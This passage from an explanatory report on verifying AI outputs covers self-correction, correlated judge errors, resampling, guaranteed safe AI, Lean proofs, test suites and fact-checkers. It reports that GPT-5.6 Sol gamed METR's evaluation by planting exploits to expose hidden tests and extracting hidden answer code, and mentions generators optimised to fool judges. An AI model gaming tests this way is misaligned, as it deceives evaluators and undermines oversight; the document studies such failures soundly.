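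The theorem implies that detection is harder than production in this setting, contrary to the usual premise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's consistent generator needs only true examples and works for any countable list of infinite sets, whereas detection from the same examples is possible for far fewer lists. The tasks are not quite comparable, though, because the generator can produce only safe statements, while the detector has to classify everything a model might produce.

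A guarantee "in the limit" also lacks most of what a test designer needs. It sets no bound on how many examples the detector requires, and nothing indicates when the detector's verdicts have become reliable. The positive result assumes that someone eventually labels every possible statement correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods would be enough, how much computation detection takes, and what happens if some labels are wrong.

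The theorem's verdict concerns a model's whole set of possible outputs, and a single false one makes the model count as hallucinating. A detector can trivially judge one fixed statement correctly in the limit by rejecting it until it appears among the true examples and accepting it from then on. That rule is eventually right about every answer key in a set of 1,000, but it relies on someone supplying the true answers. The theorem therefore does not show that checking individual keys is impossible, but it does give a reason to include known falsehoods when developing a checker, since they carry information that true statements lack.

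### Models checking their own work

The argument also requires models to judge their own work well, and they did this poorly in early tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. For the last column, the researchers used the true answers to stop the process once the model was right.

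| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When the models reviewed their own answers without access to the true ones, every result got worse, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. Debate between copies of the same model, using nine responses in total, raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 83.0%. But a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%, so the criticism itself seems to have added nothing. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and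 colleagues concluded that no earlier work had shown a prompted model successfully correcting itself from its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

These results somewhat understate how well filtering works, because a filter can discard a wrong answer without having to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures three component abilities separately. It finds that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper". The comparison covers only a few older models, but if the explanation is right, a better generator would produce fewer false keys, and each would be harder to catch.

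Part of the difficulty may come from whether the text is presented as the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct identical errors that appear to come from someone else. The average blind-spot rate was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes this to the make-up of the training data, particularly the human demonstrations that models learn from. One can have the model review an answer key in a new session, as an outside text. This should help when the model can recognize the error but does not check for it, though it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

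*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that reasoning models regularly question an earlier step before any error is obvious, which ordinary models rarely do. However, the study counts only cases that ended in a correct answer, so it does not show how often the extra questioning turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

If a model already checks its work while answering, a separate check may add little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. They measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the running example, a filter that leaves 640 true keys and 40 false ones raises the share of true keys from 80% to 94%, a gain of 14 percentage points.

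Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from other models in the same family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 family's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families. They suggest that the newer models have already gained most of the benefit of checking, though searching for phrases is a crude way to measure it.

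Mathematical and logical tasks consistently produced larger gains than the others, as expected from the difference between computational and factual checking. For factual questions, then, having a model approve the answer keys it wrote is the least promising arrangement. A model from another family is a better choice if it does not make the same errors.

### Errors that different models share

Different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same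 company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

This is the nearest available evidence on m, the share of false keys that a tested model reproduces. If a tested model is wrong on half of the questions for which the generator wrote a false key, and its answer matches the key on 60% of those, m is 0.3. It would probably be lower for open questions, which have more possible wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key to mark the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

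Shared errors also weaken a panel of model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. With an average correlation of 0.21, the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

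False reference labels could account for some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, all the judges that choose correctly are marked wrong together. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% and independent errors would show a correlation of about 0.56, the same as the observed figure. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation in the panel of ten. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so false labels made up a much smaller part of their apparent errors. The result for the three stronger models therefore needs to be tested with carefully verified labels. Preferences between responses also may not be a good guide to factual checking.

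Davidson and colleagues tested models on factual material with well-established answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 both accepted the same false share price in 3.0% of cases, 3.3 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. For basketball scores, they did so in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times the expected rate.

Changing the type of judge may not fix the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is shared training, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

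Hossain and colleagues obtained more independent evidence when they combined six frontier models with five small open ones. The equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on the same examples, so a more varied panel is not necessarily more accurate.

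## What a strong verifier must do

A strong verifier accepts few wrong outputs and rejects few right ones. It checks the property that matters, makes different mistakes from the generator, and stays reliable when someone selects outputs for their ability to pass. It also gives a reason that someone else can check. Failing to meet even one of these requirements can make a verifier fail.

### Few false acceptances, few false rejections

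Suppose a proofreader compares each of the 1,000 generated answer keys with a reliable reference book and notes the page, but overlooks half of the discrepancies at random. He rejects no true keys. Because his oversights are random, they are uncorrelated with the generator's mistakes and nobody can exploit them. But his false acceptance rate is 50%, so 100 of the 200 false keys stay in the set.

A verifier that accepts a key only with a complete formal proof has the opposite fault. It accepts no false keys, but it rejects nearly every question about history, law or medicine, including the good ones. The remaining questions would be mostly mathematical, so the test would no longer measure what its designers intended.

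False rejections do the most damage when there is no second attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses public records of a software agent working on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 32.5% of the tasks with one attempt at each. When a language model discarded the attempts it rated below 50%, the share fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded attempts were correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

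Bayes' rule combines both error rates into the residual error, which is the probability that an accepted item is wrong. Let w be the share of items that are wrong before the check, F the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate. Then

residual error = wF / (wF + (1 − w)(1 − R)).

The numerator is the share of all items that are wrong and that the verifier accepts. The denominator is the share of all items that it accepts. The table applies the formula to a verifier that accepts 95% of correct items and 10% of wrong ones.

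| Bad items among 1,000 | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Total accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 760 | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 400 | 570 | 40 | 610 | 6.6% |
| 600 | 380 | 60 | 440 | 13.6% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows, but the residual error is more than five times as high in the last row as in the first. A low residual error on one dataset therefore does not guarantee a low one on another, especially if the new questions are harder for the generator.

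The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The check multiplies the ratio of bad to good items by F/(1 − R). Here that multiplier is 0.10/0.95, so the check cuts the odds of an error by a factor of 9.5. To reduce the residual error to 1% with the same false rejection rate, the verifier could accept at most 3.8% of bad items if 200 of the 1,000 were bad, and at most 0.6% if 600 were.

### Trying again until something passes

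A designer who needs 1,000 questions and has only 780 could generate replacements until 1,000 have passed. This would take about 1,280 questions in total and leave about 26 false keys among the 1,000, which is still 2.6%. The replacements come from the same generator and pass the same verifier, so Bayes' rule gives them the same residual error.

Iyengar derives a formula for a related procedure, in which a generator makes N independent attempts at one question and the designer picks at random among the accepted ones. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a right answer is

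(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts raise the second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, but they do not change a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are right. With the running example's average rates, a is 0.76 and s is 0.78. The chance of getting a right key is 76% with one attempt, 93% with two and 96% with three, but it cannot exceed a/s, which is 97.4%, however many attempts are made.

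If some questions are harder than others, retrying can make the dataset worse. Suppose the generator always gets 750 of the questions right but succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts at the other 250. The first attempt produces 200 false keys as before, and a single check keeps 780 questions, 20 of which have false keys. If the designer instead retries every question until a key passes, the dataset keeps all 1,000 questions, but about 74 have false keys. This happens because retrying keeps all the hard questions, most of which the single check removed, and about 30% of their accepted keys are false.

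In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming. They had models write many solutions to each short task in two benchmarks, at least 200 per task in one. They accepted solutions that passed the benchmark's original test cases, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which were correct. The share of false solutions rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks quickly and the remaining tasks were harder. For some weaker models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of retrying could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

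Stroebl and colleagues also considered penalties for false solutions. When the penalty for a false solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if making an attempt carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false solution was high enough, it was better to make no attempts. A false answer key probably does more harm than a missing question, so a designer should usually drop a question after a few rejections.

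The models in that study are old, and its verifiers were tests written by people. But *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-checked answers that had passed a verifier and found that the share of false ones grew with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models doing the same re-check underestimated how many were false.

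A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but a verifier may accept a larger share of them. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although their main comparison concerns the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Both results can hold at once. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and every correct solution passed, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong one's. A designer who switches to a better generator should remeasure the false acceptance rate, since the old figure may be far too low.

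### What a second verifier adds

Suppose a verifier from the same model family as the generator rejects 90% of the false keys planted to test it. It rejects few true keys and cites a web page for each verdict. But the generator learned its mistakes from the same web pages, and the verifier accepts 60% of the generator's own false keys, so 120 false keys remain instead of 20. The formula should use the false acceptance rate for the errors this generator makes, and planted errors may give a poor estimate of that rate.

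Similar reasoning applies when a designer adds another verifier. The table assumes that each verifier accepts 95% of good items and 10% of bad ones, and that 200 of the 1,000 items are bad.

| Rule for keeping an item | Good items kept | Bad items kept | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Both accept, independent errors | 722 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Both accept, identical errors | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
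| Either accepts, independent errors | 798 | 38 | 4.5% |

When an item must pass both verifiers, the second should be measured by how many of the 20 bad items that passed the first also pass it. If the two verifiers' acceptances of bad items have a correlation of ρ, both accept a share 0.01 + 0.09ρ of all bad items. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three frontier judges. At that correlation, about 12 bad items would pass both verifiers. This is a rough estimate, because the measured correlation covers wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

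Safety engineers multiply failure rates in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two components fail independently, and each fails at most once in n cases, they will fail together at most once in n² cases. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that detects objects with different kinds of sensor. Two language models trained on much the same text are less likely to fail independently than a camera and a laser scanner.

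Taking a majority vote among more judges does not necessarily help either. Iyengar shows that, when a question has many candidate answers, a majority vote makes accepted answers more reliable only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine, using the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges.

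On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, voting over nine verdicts raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase for the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, so a vote mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA's science questions, voting over nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions that ended with a right answer. A designer would need a sample of items with known answers to find out whether voting helps on a given task.

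### Checking the property that matters

One programming task in the study by Stroebl and colleagues asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original test cases contained only whole numbers. Such tests may be completely accurate for whole numbers, and they are independent of any generator and anyone can rerun them, but they do not cover decimals.

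A verifier has coverage if it checks everything that would make an output unfit for use. Error rates measured only for the property the verifier checks do not reveal a gap in coverage. Suppose that 100 of the 800 questions with true keys in the running example were ambiguous, and the verifier checked only whether each key was a correct answer. About 95 of the ambiguous questions would pass, along with the 20 false keys. The measured residual error would still be 2.6%, but nearly 15% of the accepted items would be defective.

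### Outputs selected to pass

An error rate measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs selected or optimised to pass. Suppose a model judge accepts 10% of false keys, the ones that include an invented citation. If a developer trains the generator to get more keys accepted, it may learn to add a citation to every key. The judge would then accept all 200 false keys along with 760 true ones, for a residual error of 20.8%, slightly higher than with no verifier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

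Keeping the highest-scoring candidate also applies selection pressure, even without training. The result depends on how reliable the highest scores are, which may differ from how reliable the scores are on average. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines the outputs of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for the random choice.

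A capable model may also search for weaknesses in the scoring during the test. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

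METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
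| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the choice of rule also determines whether the model appears ahead of its rivals. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

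Treating cheating as failure is the sensible default, because the score should reflect tasks that the model solved as intended. But the score then depends on another verifier to detect cheating, and any exploit that METR missed would still count as a success. Scoring cheating as failure may also understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so writing clearer tasks may be part of the remedy.

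### A reason that someone else can check

A verifier could have every property described so far and still return only the word "accept". Its past record would justify trusting it on average, but would not help anyone settle a dispute about a particular item or notice when that record no longer applied.

Some verdicts can come with their own evidence. If an answer key lists 8,051 as not prime, a verifier can add that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can do the multiplication, and the result holds even if the verifier is unreliable or an adversary chose the example. A useful reason must give the reader something to test independently, which a fluent explanation may not do.

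### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the most demanding use of checkable reasons. They argue that testing cannot rule out rare failures in AI systems, particularly if someone is actively looking for them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, they point out, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

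- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and includes the uncertainty in that description.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of the simpler examples is a language model that translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification requires the translated program to behave like the original and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

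Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standardised set of tests is at level 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length, and people need to understand only those lines.

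A correct proof checker also resists selection, because it rejects every false proof, no matter how many an AI system tries. The remaining risks are that the specification is incomplete or the world model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the second risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

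Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer running the software. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

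Dickson expects living things to be much harder to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need precise data about its starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

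*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a body, by checking whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell and rejecting it if there is any doubt. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, so the method produces more false rejections in return for fewer false acceptances. The reply also suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, safer one if reality departs from the model.

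This answers Dickson's demand for exact simulation better than it answers Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to establish that the simplified model leaves out nothing dangerous. Dickson mentions that a harmful DNA sequence could also enter a cell through gene editing, which a check of viral proteins would not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because others can then examine the assumptions, though they may still be false.

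The co-author also replied that the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and software better than chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify formally what is safe. The approach is similarly limited for most factual test questions. For example, a world model could confirm Adam Kalai's birthday only if it already contained the date.

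## Proofs, tests, fact-checkers and model judges

Programs that check mathematical proofs already provide something close to the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI systems. For most other outputs, people who build evaluations have to use weaker verifiers: test suites, fact-checkers, consistency checks and model judges. When any of these verifiers, including a proof checker, accepts an item, the item has met a narrower standard than correctness.

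### Formal proof

A formal proof is a list of statements in which every entry is either an axiom or follows from earlier entries. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's version of the rule: a statement B can join the list if some statement A and the statement "A implies B" both appear above it. For example:

1. 83 × 97 = 8,051.
2. If 83 × 97 = 8,051, then 8,051 is not prime.
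3. 8,051 is not prime.

A full proof would derive lines 1 and 2 from the axioms of arithmetic. Line 3 then follows from those two lines, and a computer can check that step because doing so doesn't require knowing what a prime number is.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write such proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that no step is missing. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains that a translated proof usually counts as a success if Lean accepts the code and the code adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

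The kernel can have bugs. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of something false. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, one protection is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

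The same article describes a proof that only a machine could check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's model Claude. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and expressed "full confidence" in the result the next day.

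Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a model mistranslates "primes" as "odd numbers". The new statement is easy to prove, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1). Lean will accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

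### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain issues. Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

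OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

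None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean should catch a sign error that breaks an argument, but this case is weak evidence that it caught such errors elsewhere, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code.

OpenAI had met a higher standard in August, when the model wrote a Lean proof for every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first this time too. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. He considered seven notable, and only one of those had a formal verification, Infobae reports.

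Even a manuscript with accepted Lean code may contain a faulty argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, the result stands, but nobody has mechanically checked the proof in the paper.

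Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the proofs that hallucination is inevitable, this result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so a person can still confirm that one clear sentence has a correct translation.

That confirmation still needs to be done. Xena advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, and notes that nobody has done so systematically for OpenAI's October release. The share of mistranslated statements among the roughly 325 manuscripts with Lean code is therefore unknown.

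When a designer uses Lean to check generated mathematics questions, the generator may misread its own question and base the formal statement on that misreading. Lean can then certify the answer to a different question. A person should compare the formal statement with the question, which usually takes far less time than checking the proof.

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and a pass shows only that the program gave the expected outputs on those inputs. A pass is also only as reliable as the expected outputs, which the SWE-bench audits often found to be flawed.

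In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well generated test suites catch human mistakes. They collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions each, and calculated the share of these submissions that each suite rejected. This detection rate is one minus the false acceptance rate.

When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, few of their test cases agreed with a correct solution. The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect programs. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily but did much worse on the official contest tests, probably because a model that misses a special case when solving a problem also misses it when writing tests.

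A safer method is to use a model only for the test inputs and have a trusted program calculate the expected outputs. This avoids wrong expected outputs, which would make the test suite reject correct programs. With 100 random inputs per problem, such suites caught 82.9% of the incorrect programs.

More inputs would not have helped much, because similar inputs tend to catch the same bugs. Let p be the average chance that one test case exposes a given bug and ρ the average correlation between test cases. Ma and colleagues estimate that n test cases are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, the same formula that Hossain and colleagues use for panels of judges. As n grows, the detection rate approaches

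1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

Suppose each test case has a 10% chance of catching the bug (p) and the correlation between cases (ρ) is 0.05. A hundred independent cases would almost certainly catch the bug, but a hundred correlated ones would catch it about 83% of the time. A thousand correlated cases would catch it about 87% of the time, and adding more would never raise that above 88%.

Ma and colleagues also found that model-written programs fail in similar ways, while human mistakes are much more varied. Test suites built mainly from model-generated material missed a much larger share of the bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones.

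Tests can miss bugs in model-written code as well as in human code, so the gaps matter even when only language models will take the test. The researchers took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. LiveCodeBench had therefore overstated the models' ability, especially on the hard problems, which best separate strong models from weak ones.

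Their remedy, SAGA, gives the model ten correct human solutions to a problem, which it uses to find the special cases that careful programmers guard against. The model also compares incorrect submissions with the same person's later corrections to find inputs on which they differ. A trusted program still calculates the outputs. The table gives results for 270 recent problems with 50 test cases each.

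| Method | Incorrect programs caught | Problems with every known incorrect program caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, trusted outputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA cuts the false acceptance rate from 19% to 9%. But these problems had an average of 41 incorrect submissions each, so about four per problem still passed. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, switching to SAGA's tests lowered the models' average pass rate by about a tenth and swapped the order of two of them.

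The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably write better tests. SAGA also depends on past submissions, which newly generated tasks do not have. A designer could ask several people to attempt a sample of the new tasks, then check whether the test suite rejects their incorrect solutions.

### Fact-checkers

Most automatic fact-checkers for long texts work in three steps. For example, a model might generate a rationale that reads "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian writer, won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023."

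1. The checker splits the text into claims: that Fosse is Norwegian, that he is a writer, and that he won the prize in 2023. It has to replace pronouns with names, because nobody can check "he won it" in isolation.
2. It retrieves evidence for each claim from a search engine, a database or a document that the user supplies.
3. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, usually with a language model.

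When a fact-checker accepts a text, it certifies only that the evidence supports the claims it extracted. The evidence may be false, and the checker may have missed claims that matter. A mistake in any step can change the verdict. For example, if the checker drops a year when it splits a rationale into claims, it may accept the rationale even though the year is wrong. If its search finds a page from before the 2024 Olympics, it may confirm that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Games.

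FActScore (2023) established this approach by splitting biographies into short claims and reporting the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web searches. Newer checkers, such as the judge in HalluHard, read more of each source.

Other current systems check a text against evidence supplied with it instead of searching for evidence. Gong and Chen (2026) study one such system, a small model, in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*. In their example, a coding assistant reports that all tests passed, but the log records two failures. The model receives the report and the log, and lists the passages in the report that the log does not support.

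In a test on 2,015 responses by coding agents, the checker missed 226 of the 1,014 that contained an unsupported passage and flagged 87 of the 1,001 that did not. Its false acceptance rate is therefore 22% and its false rejection rate is 9%. If it performed equally well on the running example, and someone supplied a reliable source for every question, it would keep about 730 true keys and 45 false ones, a residual error of nearly 6%.

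The result depends heavily on the material. Gong and Chen report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty responses caught. The score was 83.4 on the coding agents' responses and 98.6 on a set of software documentation. However, the documentation's labels were checked less carefully, and some of its errors were recognizable without the evidence. The benchmark also contains errors that its makers introduced by editing the text, which may be easier or harder to find than those a generator makes by itself.

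The researchers mainly wanted to reduce the computation that checking requires. The checker starts its output with either an empty list or the first entry in a list of errors, so its verdict is known before it describes any error. Stopping there cut processing time by 85% with almost no change in the F1 score. Users can therefore screen a large dataset quickly and request details only about flagged items. Because the checker describes errors after giving its verdict, a reviewer should check the quoted passage against the evidence and not treat it as the basis for the decision.

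### Consistency checks

Consistency checks need no outside source. They rely on the fact that a model often gives different answers to the same question when it is guessing. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures this variation. The checker asks the question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Jon Fosse" and "The winner was Fosse" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

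H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If seven agree on one answer and three on another, H is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The checker rejects the answer if H is above a chosen threshold.

Acceptance therefore shows only that the model answers consistently. A model that guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday will usually give scattered dates and fail the check. But a model that learned from a faulty source that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize may answer "Murakami" ten times out of ten. H is then 0, as it would be if the model consistently gave the true answer. More samples would not help, because they would all contain the same name.

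Suppose 120 of the 200 false keys in the running example come from arbitrary guesses and 80 from errors that the generator makes consistently. A perfect consistency check would remove the 120 but leave the 80, so about 9% of the remaining keys would still be false.

Repeating every question takes a lot of compute, so some checkers look for uncertainty within a single response. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use the entropy at each word-piece, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next word-pieces. They rank a new response's average entropy and highest entropy against the entropies from responses known to be free of hallucination. The score is the square root of the two ranks multiplied together, and a high score suggests a hallucination. If the average ranks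 above 80% of the reference values and the highest above 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.87.

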